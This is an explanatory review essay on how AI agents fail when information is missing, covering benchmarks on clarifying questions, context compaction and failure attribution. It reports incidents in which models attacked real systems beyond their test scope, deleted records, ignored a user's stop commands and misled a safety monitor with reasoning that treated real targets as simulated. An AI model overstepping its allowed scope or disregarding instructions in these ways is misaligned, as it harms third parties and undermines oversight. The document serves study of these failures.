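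This account gives Irregular's position only indirectly. Anthropic says Irregular worked with it on the review and was also conducting its own investigation. Calling the cause a "misunderstanding" divides it between the two companies without specifying which of them misunderstood what. By September, Anthropic was describing the proximate cause as a configuration error in a third party's environment, which attributes the cause more to Irregular. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* names Irregular as the builder of all four evaluations. But Anthropic wrote the false statement in the prompts and could have checked the connection before relying on it.

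Within six weeks of its July account, Anthropic had accepted the obvious objection that the models' judgement failed too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task to the operational failure. The September assessment called these *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. It also conceded that Anthropic should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. The experiments on reasoning text described earlier also support this caution. The July claim about the models' goals has survived so far, as Anthropic still found no sign that any model had a goal beyond finishing its exercise.

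Both the connection and the models' judgement pass the but-for test. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment, but a different model in the same environment might also have avoided the harm. When Anthropic let other models take over at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 never went ahead on the next turn, whereas Mythos 5 usually did. But newer models don't always do better. Opus 5 almost always went ahead as well when it took over at the point where the research model started on its neighbours.

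Anthropic bears some of the responsibility for the models' judgement. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting that they cannot be completed. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, additional training of this kind reduced the median score for biased reasoning from 4 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause, but it notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Their strong initial belief that the systems were simulated may therefore have come from training as well as from the prompt.

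### A test without the false premise

In a separate incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model tried to attack a real software project after failing at its assigned task. AISI found that it continued even when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, and that it often acknowledged the possible harm. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of cases, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

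This is the strongest evidence that behaviour like Mythos 5's can occur without the false statement about internet access, though the statement may still have affected the earlier incident. AISI also found that, in its reasoning, the model often treated real targets as simulated, so it could reach the same false conclusion without the statement.

The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an outright statement stopped the model's original plan. Timing may partly explain this. In another Anthropic experiment with Mythos 5, a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. This also casts doubt on Anthropic's July suggestion that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. The Mythos 5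 run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so by the end the prompt was far back in the model's context.

Other developers have had similar problems. Kumari lists an incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark among those that exposed weak testing environments and access controls.

Victims have legal remedies against companies, not models. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint. Whether they must depends on the country, since many prosecutors can choose which cases to pursue. A model's false belief would not settle what its developer knew or should have known.

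### Evidence from the developer

Almost everything known about the Irregular incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models, wrote the prompts and chose what to publish. The July account blamed a configuration error, which favoured Anthropic because such an error is easier to fix than a model's judgement. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had obtained several hundred rows of a company's data, but omitted that the model had changed and deleted user records, which the September assessment includes. The September assessment is more credible where it goes against Anthropic's interests, but its claim that newer models behave better also suits Anthropic, which sells them.

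On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two details, including the claim that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, when it had got into one. The experiments are also limited because Anthropic used language models to classify most of the answers and started the reruns from edited transcripts with simulated responses. But it published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that incident.

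Such a transcript can mislead even an automated monitor. Reasoning text helped the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment, but it hindered one of Anthropic's own monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. That monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions without the reasoning and about 1% with it, because the repeated claims about a simulation led the monitor, like the model, to treat the systems as simulated.

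Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, for an outside view. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week investigation, with access to further transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by mid-October Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on incidents. Anthropic could require narrow redactions, but METR could publicly dispute them. The report also notes a remaining concern about independence, since AI companies choose their own reviewers.

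METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the four incidents yet. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed a different document for METR, using only Anthropic's internal report and under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. A further METR report, on 5 November, concerned how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and was separate from the inquiry into the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

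## Experiments that withhold information from agents

After an incident, nobody can observe what the agent would have done with the missing fact. Anthropic came close by replaying edited transcripts, but it started from a handful of unusual runs. Other researchers withhold information deliberately, giving an agent the same task under three conditions: with all the information it needs, without one fact, and without that fact but with a way to recover it, by asking a user or looking it up. Worse performance without the fact indicates that it matters to the task, and improvement in the third condition indicates that the agent can find missing information.

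### Asking the user

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models as agents repairing bugs from incomplete reports. It used 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. GPT-4o shortened the reports, cutting details such as error messages and code. It also played the user, answering the agents' questions from the full report. All six models did significantly better when they were required to ask questions than when they had only the shortened report. With questions required, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so agents could learn slightly more by asking than the full report contained.

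Most models seldom asked questions when they had a choice. In a separate experiment, each model received either a full or a shortened report and could ask questions about it. The prompt either mentioned this option neutrally or stressed that asking was critical to success. In the table, a missed question means that the model didn't ask about a shortened report, and a needless question means that it asked about a full one.

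| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions changed how often most of them asked, but only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. When encouraged, Llama asked about nearly every report, complete or not, which is hardly better than never asking, as Qwen did.

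The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they would have scored an agent that studied the code first and asked later as failing to ask, even though studying the code first would often be better. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code and then ask about what they couldn't find there, and Claude Sonnet 4 learned about as much from four questions as Qwen did from six.

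More recent models differ just as widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three of them incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's sessions and halfway through Claude's. A question at that stage may be early enough to correct a report, but it can't prevent a deletion that the agent has already carried out.

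*LHAW* (2026) removes facts from long tasks and counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. On coding tasks, the option to ask questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 points to 91%, as high as with the full instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the incomplete coding tasks and gained nothing from asking. The finding that models hardly ever ask unprompted is therefore out of date for some models, but models still often fail to ask when they should.

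### Checking before an irreversible action

An agent that makes a wrong assumption in a bug fix can usually try again. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assumptions behind actions that the agent couldn't undo. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but there are two reservations in that name. The researchers wrote 16 such tasks and varied what the search tool returned. They ran 36 earlier agents and, in selected conditions, three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra). The table shows how often the agents carried out the action.

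| Matching records | What the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

A count of two means the name doesn't identify a single reservation, yet the earlier agents acted anyway in over half of the runs. Most of them could report the count when the researchers asked separately, so they had the information but didn't use it. The newest models always opened the second record and then didn't act. They still acted almost every time when only one record matched, so they weren't simply refusing all irreversible actions.

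When the search tool hid the second record completely, even the newest models cancelled the reservation they could see. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better here without asking. Let P₁ be the probability that an agent acts before its first question when one record matches, and P₂ the same probability when two match. Then

|P₁ − P₂| ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance between what the agent can observe in the two situations, meaning the largest difference in probability that any set of observations has between them. If d is 0.05 and the agent acts 98% of the time on one record, it must act at least 93% of the time on two. If the observations are identical, d is zero and the agent can't be more careful in the dangerous case than in the safe one. Its only protection is to ask every time, and whoever designed the search tool has made that necessary.

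Prompting is limited for the same reason. A line restricting agents to what the user's words authorised reduced how often they acted when the tool showed a count from 54% to 9%, but it also made most agents more than 20 percentage points less likely to act when only one record existed. Where the tool hid the second record, the line made agents act less often without helping them tell the cases apart. More reasoning worked better. At low reasoning effort, the open model gpt-oss-120b opened the counted record in under 10% of runs. At high effort, it opened the record in over 90%, acted in under 5% when there were two records, and nearly always acted when there was only one.

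Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of a hidden record in a more realistic setting by modifying a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop. Its lookup tool returns the first customer with a given name and postcode, so they added a second customer who shared both. When the tool returned this stranger, 13 earlier agents changed the stranger's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Showing the agents both customers reduced the errors but often led them to reveal the stranger's details. A lookup that asked for the user's street and returned an account only if it matched prevented both problems. Agents completed 66.5% of the tasks with this lookup, compared with 66.0% when there was no second customer. However, the simulated user knew the street and told the truth, and a fraudster might know it too.

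The newest models did well in these tests when something pointed them to the missing fact. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) made agents work out what to check. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, an agent had to confirm that the charge was a duplicate and that the rules allowed a refund. In 131 cases that called for a single action, Claude Opus 5 acted before it had all the required evidence in 39% to 43% of the runs in which it acted, depending on its scaffolding (the code that feeds a model inputs and carries out its actions). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range was 46% to 50%. Yet when the researchers described an action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it, both models were right at least 94% of the time.

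These figures don't measure how often agents caused harm. Lin and colleagues counted an action as premature even if it turned out to be correct, and they decided which evidence each action required. By the value-of-information standard, some of that evidence may not have been worth gathering. Zhao and colleagues also require an agent to look or ask however unlikely a second record is, which is reasonable for cancelling flights but would be excessive for many everyday actions.

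It is harder to excuse agents that look for decisive evidence, don't get it and act anyway. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and ran them with DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models. The models became much less likely to act, but still acted in about half the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where a model acted, it called the tool that should have returned the record, though possibly only after acting. A warning in the prompt that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

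The agents were more careful when the user reassured them. When the user claimed that someone had already checked the missing record, the agents acted in 6 to 10 of 43 cases, down from 20 to 23. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when a user asked agents to delete a folder and wrongly called it empty. Agents that saw an item count of one deleted the folder in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user hadn't mentioned its contents. The claim apparently gave them something to check against the record. But a false claim that only one reservation existed raised the rate of action from 65% to 78%, even though the count contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check claims about the record they are about to change but trust claims about other records. If so, agents could easily fail to check a false statement about a whole environment, like the one in Anthropic's tests.

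### Instructions that arrive gradually

People often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages say that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably say three hours, but the right answer is five because melting reduces his gain to 12 an hour.

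The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, such as programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete in one message. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction as pieces explains little of the loss. The models mostly became less consistent. Their performance in good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

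Laban and colleagues traced this partly to models answering too early, based on assumptions about what the user hadn't yet said. The models then relied too much on those answers when new information arrived. Repeating every piece of information at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it achieved with complete instructions. The model had all the facts by then, but its earlier mistakes were still in the conversation.

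Nobody told the models that more information was coming, which made the task harder. It was also easier in one respect, because they could answer repeatedly and the conversation ended as soon as one answer was right. In practice, an agent that has acted on an early assumption may not get a second attempt.

The effect persists in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The improvement may be smaller, because the article describes the new loss as relative to the list version, and the original loss would have been about 36% by that measure. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with document search, and the highest-scoring model lost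 an average of 5.4 points out of 100 when the request was spread over several turns.

Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models to wait until they have enough information, then answer as they would a complete instruction. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on gradually revealed tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%. The result shows that models can be trained not to answer too early, but because Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, it doesn't show how much newer models would gain.

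### Too little exploration

In all of these tests, a user or a database holds the missing fact, but sometimes an agent can learn a fact only by trying something. The standard test of this is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Trying an unfamiliar option may lose a reward now but reveal a better choice for later.

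Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined three ways in which language models fail at bandit problems and noughts and crosses. A model that shows *greediness* settles too early on the best option it has seen. One with *frequency bias* repeats whichever action appears most often in its record. One with a *knowing-doing gap* fails to act on what it knows, as when it describes the right strategy and then does something else. The agents described earlier that cancelled a reservation even though they could report a count of two had the same problem.

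Later work suggests that models still explore too little. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found too little exploration both when two options had equally low rewards and when one was clearly better. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning texts, but a stronger stated intention to explore hardly led to more novel choices. Giving the models a tool that estimated uncertainty strengthened the link between stated intention and choices. Despite their stated intention, these models may have been unable to identify which choices would be informative. That is not quite the same as identifying the right action and failing to take it.

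Training can increase or reduce exploration. Schmied and colleagues increased it by training a model on its own written reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. But in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, the share of important features that Qwen3-4B discovered in an unfamiliar environment fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. A likely explanation is that a bandit rewards exploration directly, while an agent can often complete a familiar task without exploring. Training that rewards only finished tasks might therefore produce agents that check less.

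### Information that the agent used to have

An agent can also lose a fact it was given at the start. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long task outgrows the window, the agent replaces it with a summary or a selection of passages, a process called *context compaction*. From then on, the model receives only the shorter version. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that agents often compact earlier than they have to, because models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer, an effect called *context rot*.

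In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can give access to their accounts. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." OpenClaw then deleted hundreds of her emails. According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

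If that is right, the agent could have learned of the instruction only by asking Yue or rereading her original message, if the scaffolding kept it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a partly AI-generated record, instead says that the agent malfunctioned by ignoring a safety rule. But an agent can't ignore a rule that its software has removed from its context. The software controlled what was kept, so most of the responsibility for the lost instruction would lie with the software's design.

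Compaction doesn't fully explain what happened, though. A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue telling the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it continued to run commands. She sent these messages during the deletions, so the earlier loss of her instruction can't explain why the agent didn't stop. The software may have held the messages back until the agent finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. Yue was also unsure of the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and thought she might have missed one.

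A later experiment reproduced the central part of her account. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gave an agent an inbox to clean up and forbade it to delete anything without approval. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it made deletions afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. When the user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13, so the reminder helped but did not reliably prevent them. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages, so they may not be fully independent.

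*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests whether agents exceed their authority because their record has been summarised or because the summary omits the limits on what they may do. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full record or a summary that kept the limits. When the summary omitted them, agents exceeded their authority in 87% of cases. This suggests that summarising is dangerous mainly because of what it leaves out. The researchers used four "high-yield" domains, presumably ones where violations were easy to provoke, so the 87% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

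*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that forcing models to compact their context into a summary barely changed their scores on standard tasks. In real coding sessions, however, summaries dropped prohibitions and instructions about how to work six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can still finish the job when its summary keeps the goal but loses the restrictions, so a test that scores only the finished job will miss the problem.

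Software can store permissions outside the conversation, so that summarizing the conversation can't remove them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that if OpenClaw had recorded Yue's consent as structured data, a checker could have identified each unapproved deletion. This works only if the agent deletes emails through a dedicated tool. If it uses general shell commands, the checker can detect that a command ran without approval but can't identify which emails it deleted.

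### The cost of asking

An agent that asked before every step would be safe but almost useless. Even sensible questions help less as the agent asks more of them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised the average success rate on airline and shop tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more than that lowered the rate.

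Agents get most of the benefit of asking users questions from a few good ones. Zhang (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, allowed eight models between one and three questions on customer-service tasks. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Another language model estimated the demand on attention, adding a penalty for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. The average reward treats all losses alike. Losing 10% may be acceptable if the agent sometimes books an inconvenient flight, but not if the skipped question would have prevented a deletion.

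An agent can reduce this cost by asking only when the answer could change what it does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) tested a value-of-information rule that made checks depend on the consequences of the action. The rule lowered the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy, without blocking safe actions more often. It won't help an agent that is confidently wrong.

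Requests for permission create a different problem, because people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had switched on a "YOLO mode" to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining how it would affect the user's files. People are more likely to report an agent's failures than its successes, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails, but the reports do show that an agent can have a human approval step without a person actually making the decision.

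*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which users approve a whole plan, or in which the agent may do anything inside a sealed environment. It found that interrupting users according to the risk of each action was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue, and that no product had adopted it.

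The experiments on asking use simulated users who are always available, reply at once and never tire of questions. In the coding tests, they also know most of the answers. A real user may be asleep, may not know which systems share a storage volume, or may approve the hundredth request without reading it. A user's refusal may not stop the agent either. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed technically within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. The study notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected to one command but not if the user objected to the whole idea.

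## Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

In the experiments just described, the researchers knew which fact was missing because they had removed it. Someone investigating a real failure usually has only a bad result and a log of what the agents did. *Failure attribution* means using that log to identify the agent and the step responsible. Because a log can run to more than a hundred steps, researchers have tried to automate this with language models.

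### The earliest correction that would have worked

Suppose a shop uses three agents to compensate customers for late deliveries. Last month it cut the compensation from 20% of the price to 10%, but the old policy is still in its document store. The agents leave this invented log:

| Step | Agent | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks what compensation a late order earns | The question goes to the search agent |
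| 2 | Search agent | Opens a refund policy and reports it | 20% of the price |
| 3 | Coordinator | Looks up the order | €200, delivered late |
| 4 | Coordinator | Requests a 20% refund | The request goes to the payment agent |
| 5 | Payment agent | Refunds €40 | The customer gets €20 too much |

The error is visible at step 5, where the payment agent issues the wrong refund. But the payment agent paid what the coordinator requested, and the coordinator relied on the search agent. If the search agent had opened the current policy at step 2, the remaining steps would have produced the right refund.

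Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this reasoning into a definition. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(i,t) be the run that results from replacing agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

Steps 2, 4 and 5 all meet this condition, since the coordinator could have requested €20 and the payment agent could have paid it. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, so the *decisive step* is step 2 and the responsible agent is the search agent. This is the but-for test applied only to mistakes, with a rule for choosing one when several qualify.

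The definition is flawed because the actions after step t are also "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this can make a harmless slip count as the decisive step. If the coordinator had misspelt the customer's name at step 1, correcting the spelling and then every later mistake would also lead to the right refund. Later methods avoid this by changing one step and letting the same agent continue as it normally would.

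### The Who&When benchmark

To test whether models can find decisive steps, Zhang and colleagues collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm built 126 of these, each a team of GPT-4o agents tailored to one question. The other was Magentic-One, a general-purpose system designed by hand, with separate agents for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures.

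Three experts divided the logs among themselves and, for each log, named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed those until they agreed, and then checked one another's work. The work took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The labels rest on the experts' judgment of what a correction would have achieved, because nobody reran the systems to check.

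Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same answers in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it went through the log step by step and stopped at the first step it labeled a mistake. In the third, binary search, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this with that half until one step remained. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right when it wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

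| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, all three methods found the decisive step less often than guessing would. They did better when GPT-4o was given the right answer to the task. Averaged over both conditions and both kinds of system, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and hardly any step predictions were right on Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, then among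 the strongest reasoning models, were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

The methods were more useful in aggregate. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't justify blaming an agent for a particular failure.

### Scoring a diagnosis by rerunning the task

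A year later, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, still described the accuracy of the best models as modest. Higher scores have also become harder to trust. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the failures they examined. Several published methods did clearly better than such rules on other data, so some of the field's progress is real. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, on one set of 311 logs, a simple classifier that processed each step in isolation picked the labelled error every time. Since it had no information about how one step led to another, the wording of the steps must have revealed the labels.

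Rerunning the task gives a better standard because it shows whether a proposed correction works. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The simulation can return to its exact state before any step. They collected 62 failures that small models made repeatedly and gave each failure's log to 13 leading models. Each model chose one step and a replacement action, and the original agent then continued by itself.

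The score, *causal repair*, subtracts the agent's chance of recovering without help:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after repeating the original action

Canale and Soulis ran five continuations with the correction and five without it. If the agent succeeds in four of the corrected runs and one of the uncorrected runs, the diagnosis scores 60 points.

The highest-scoring model, xAI's Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3. The ranking is weak evidence of which model is better, because no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. Even choosing the most successful of the 13 corrections for each failure would have led to success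 in only 72.3% of continuations.

The original difficulty therefore persists, though in a milder form. These logs averaged 66 steps, a length at which the 2025 methods rarely found the labelled step. The comparison is loose because any step where a correction works counts as correct in ReplayRCA, while only the labelled step counts in Who&When. Results on less controlled tasks are also weaker. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures on web tasks and repaired 20% of them with a single targeted intervention, almost three times as many as the best method that restarted the whole task, which had three attempts.

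### Fourteen types of failure

An investigator can ask what kind of failure a log contains instead of looking for one step. Cemri, Pan, and colleagues (2025) developed a classification of failures called MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They read 150 logs without fixed categories in mind and derived the types by comparing cases, an approach social scientists call grounded theory. They found 14 types in three groups, which concern the system's design, coordination between agents, and checking the result.

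Human annotators agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the humans at 0.77, or 0.79 on systems that weren't used to develop the failure types. The full collection has 1,642 logs.

Five of the types concern missing or unshared information:

- *Loss of conversation history*: an agent no longer takes account of earlier messages.
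- *Conversation reset*: a dialogue unexpectedly starts again.
- *Failure to ask for clarification*: an agent goes ahead although its instructions are unclear.
- *Information withholding*: an agent has something that another agent needs and doesn't pass it on.
- *Ignored other agent's input*: an agent receives something useful and disregards it.

Each type describes what happened but doesn't establish who was responsible. Software that drops part of a conversation can make an agent appear forgetful, as may have happened when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails. In the shop's refund, the search agent unintentionally passed on false information. None of the five types fits this case, because no agent lost, withheld or ignored anything.

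MAST also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with a larger classification and found that 63% of failure episodes from GitHub belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST is based on agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some failures occur only when agents work for different parties or keep their information private.

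Finding a type of failure in a log does not show that it caused the bad result. Many successful runs in MAST's own data have missing or inadequate checks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should rerun the agent without it, or use a method validated against such reruns.

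### Decisive but reasonable

Suppose the shop's search tool had returned only the old policy, with no date. Opening it would have been the search agent's best available choice. Step 2 would still be decisive under the definition, because another action would have led to success, even if the agent could not have known that. The label may therefore show a developer where to intervene without being a reason to blame the agent.

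To judge the decision, an investigator can change what the agent sees instead of what it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the situation before the step and altering only the agent's history. In the shop's case, the investigator could add a note that the policy had expired. If the search agent then looked for a newer policy, the missing note would explain the mistake. If it opened the old one anyway, the cause was probably poor judgement. Either result is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which may leave out what drove the choice.

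Such edits can reveal causes that a reader of the log would miss. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, gave models the same wrong claims but varied where the claims seemed to come from. Models explicitly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning. So an agent may repeat an error because it made the error itself, even if it has enough information to notice it.

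Hindsight also makes decisive steps look more obvious than they were. Canale and Soulis had some models supervise the same failing runs live, without knowing how they would end. A supervisor could replace one action, but only just before something irreversible such as a refund. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when diagnosing the failures afterwards and 30.6 when supervising. The limit on when it could intervene doesn't explain the gap, because 90% of its later diagnoses named a step where it could also have intervened live. The three other models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. Even so, a correct diagnosis made afterwards doesn't show that the step looked wrong when the agent took it.

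### Several candidates, or none

The run on which the models in ReplayRCA disagreed most had 44 steps. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five. Without these corrections, it succeeded once from step 43 and never from step 34. A rule that picks the earliest effective correction would choose step 34, while a rule that picks the most reliable one would choose step 43.

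Human experts disagree too. In Luan and colleagues' data, all three annotators chose the same point in 74% of failures. At least two agreed in 96%, so disagreements usually involved one dissenter.

Researchers also define the decisive step differently. Naagarajan and Streif define it as the step that makes the goal unreachable. In the shop's log, that is step 5, because the first four steps changed nothing and the payment agent could still have refunded the right amount. The decisive step is therefore the search agent's under one definition and the payment agent's under the other. Someone who wants to protect either agent's developer can choose the definition that points to the other agent.

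Often no step meets the stricter definition. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures in simulated customer service and found such a step in only 66 (11%). Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human when it could still have completed the task. By convention, an omission is labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which explains why always naming the last step scores so well.

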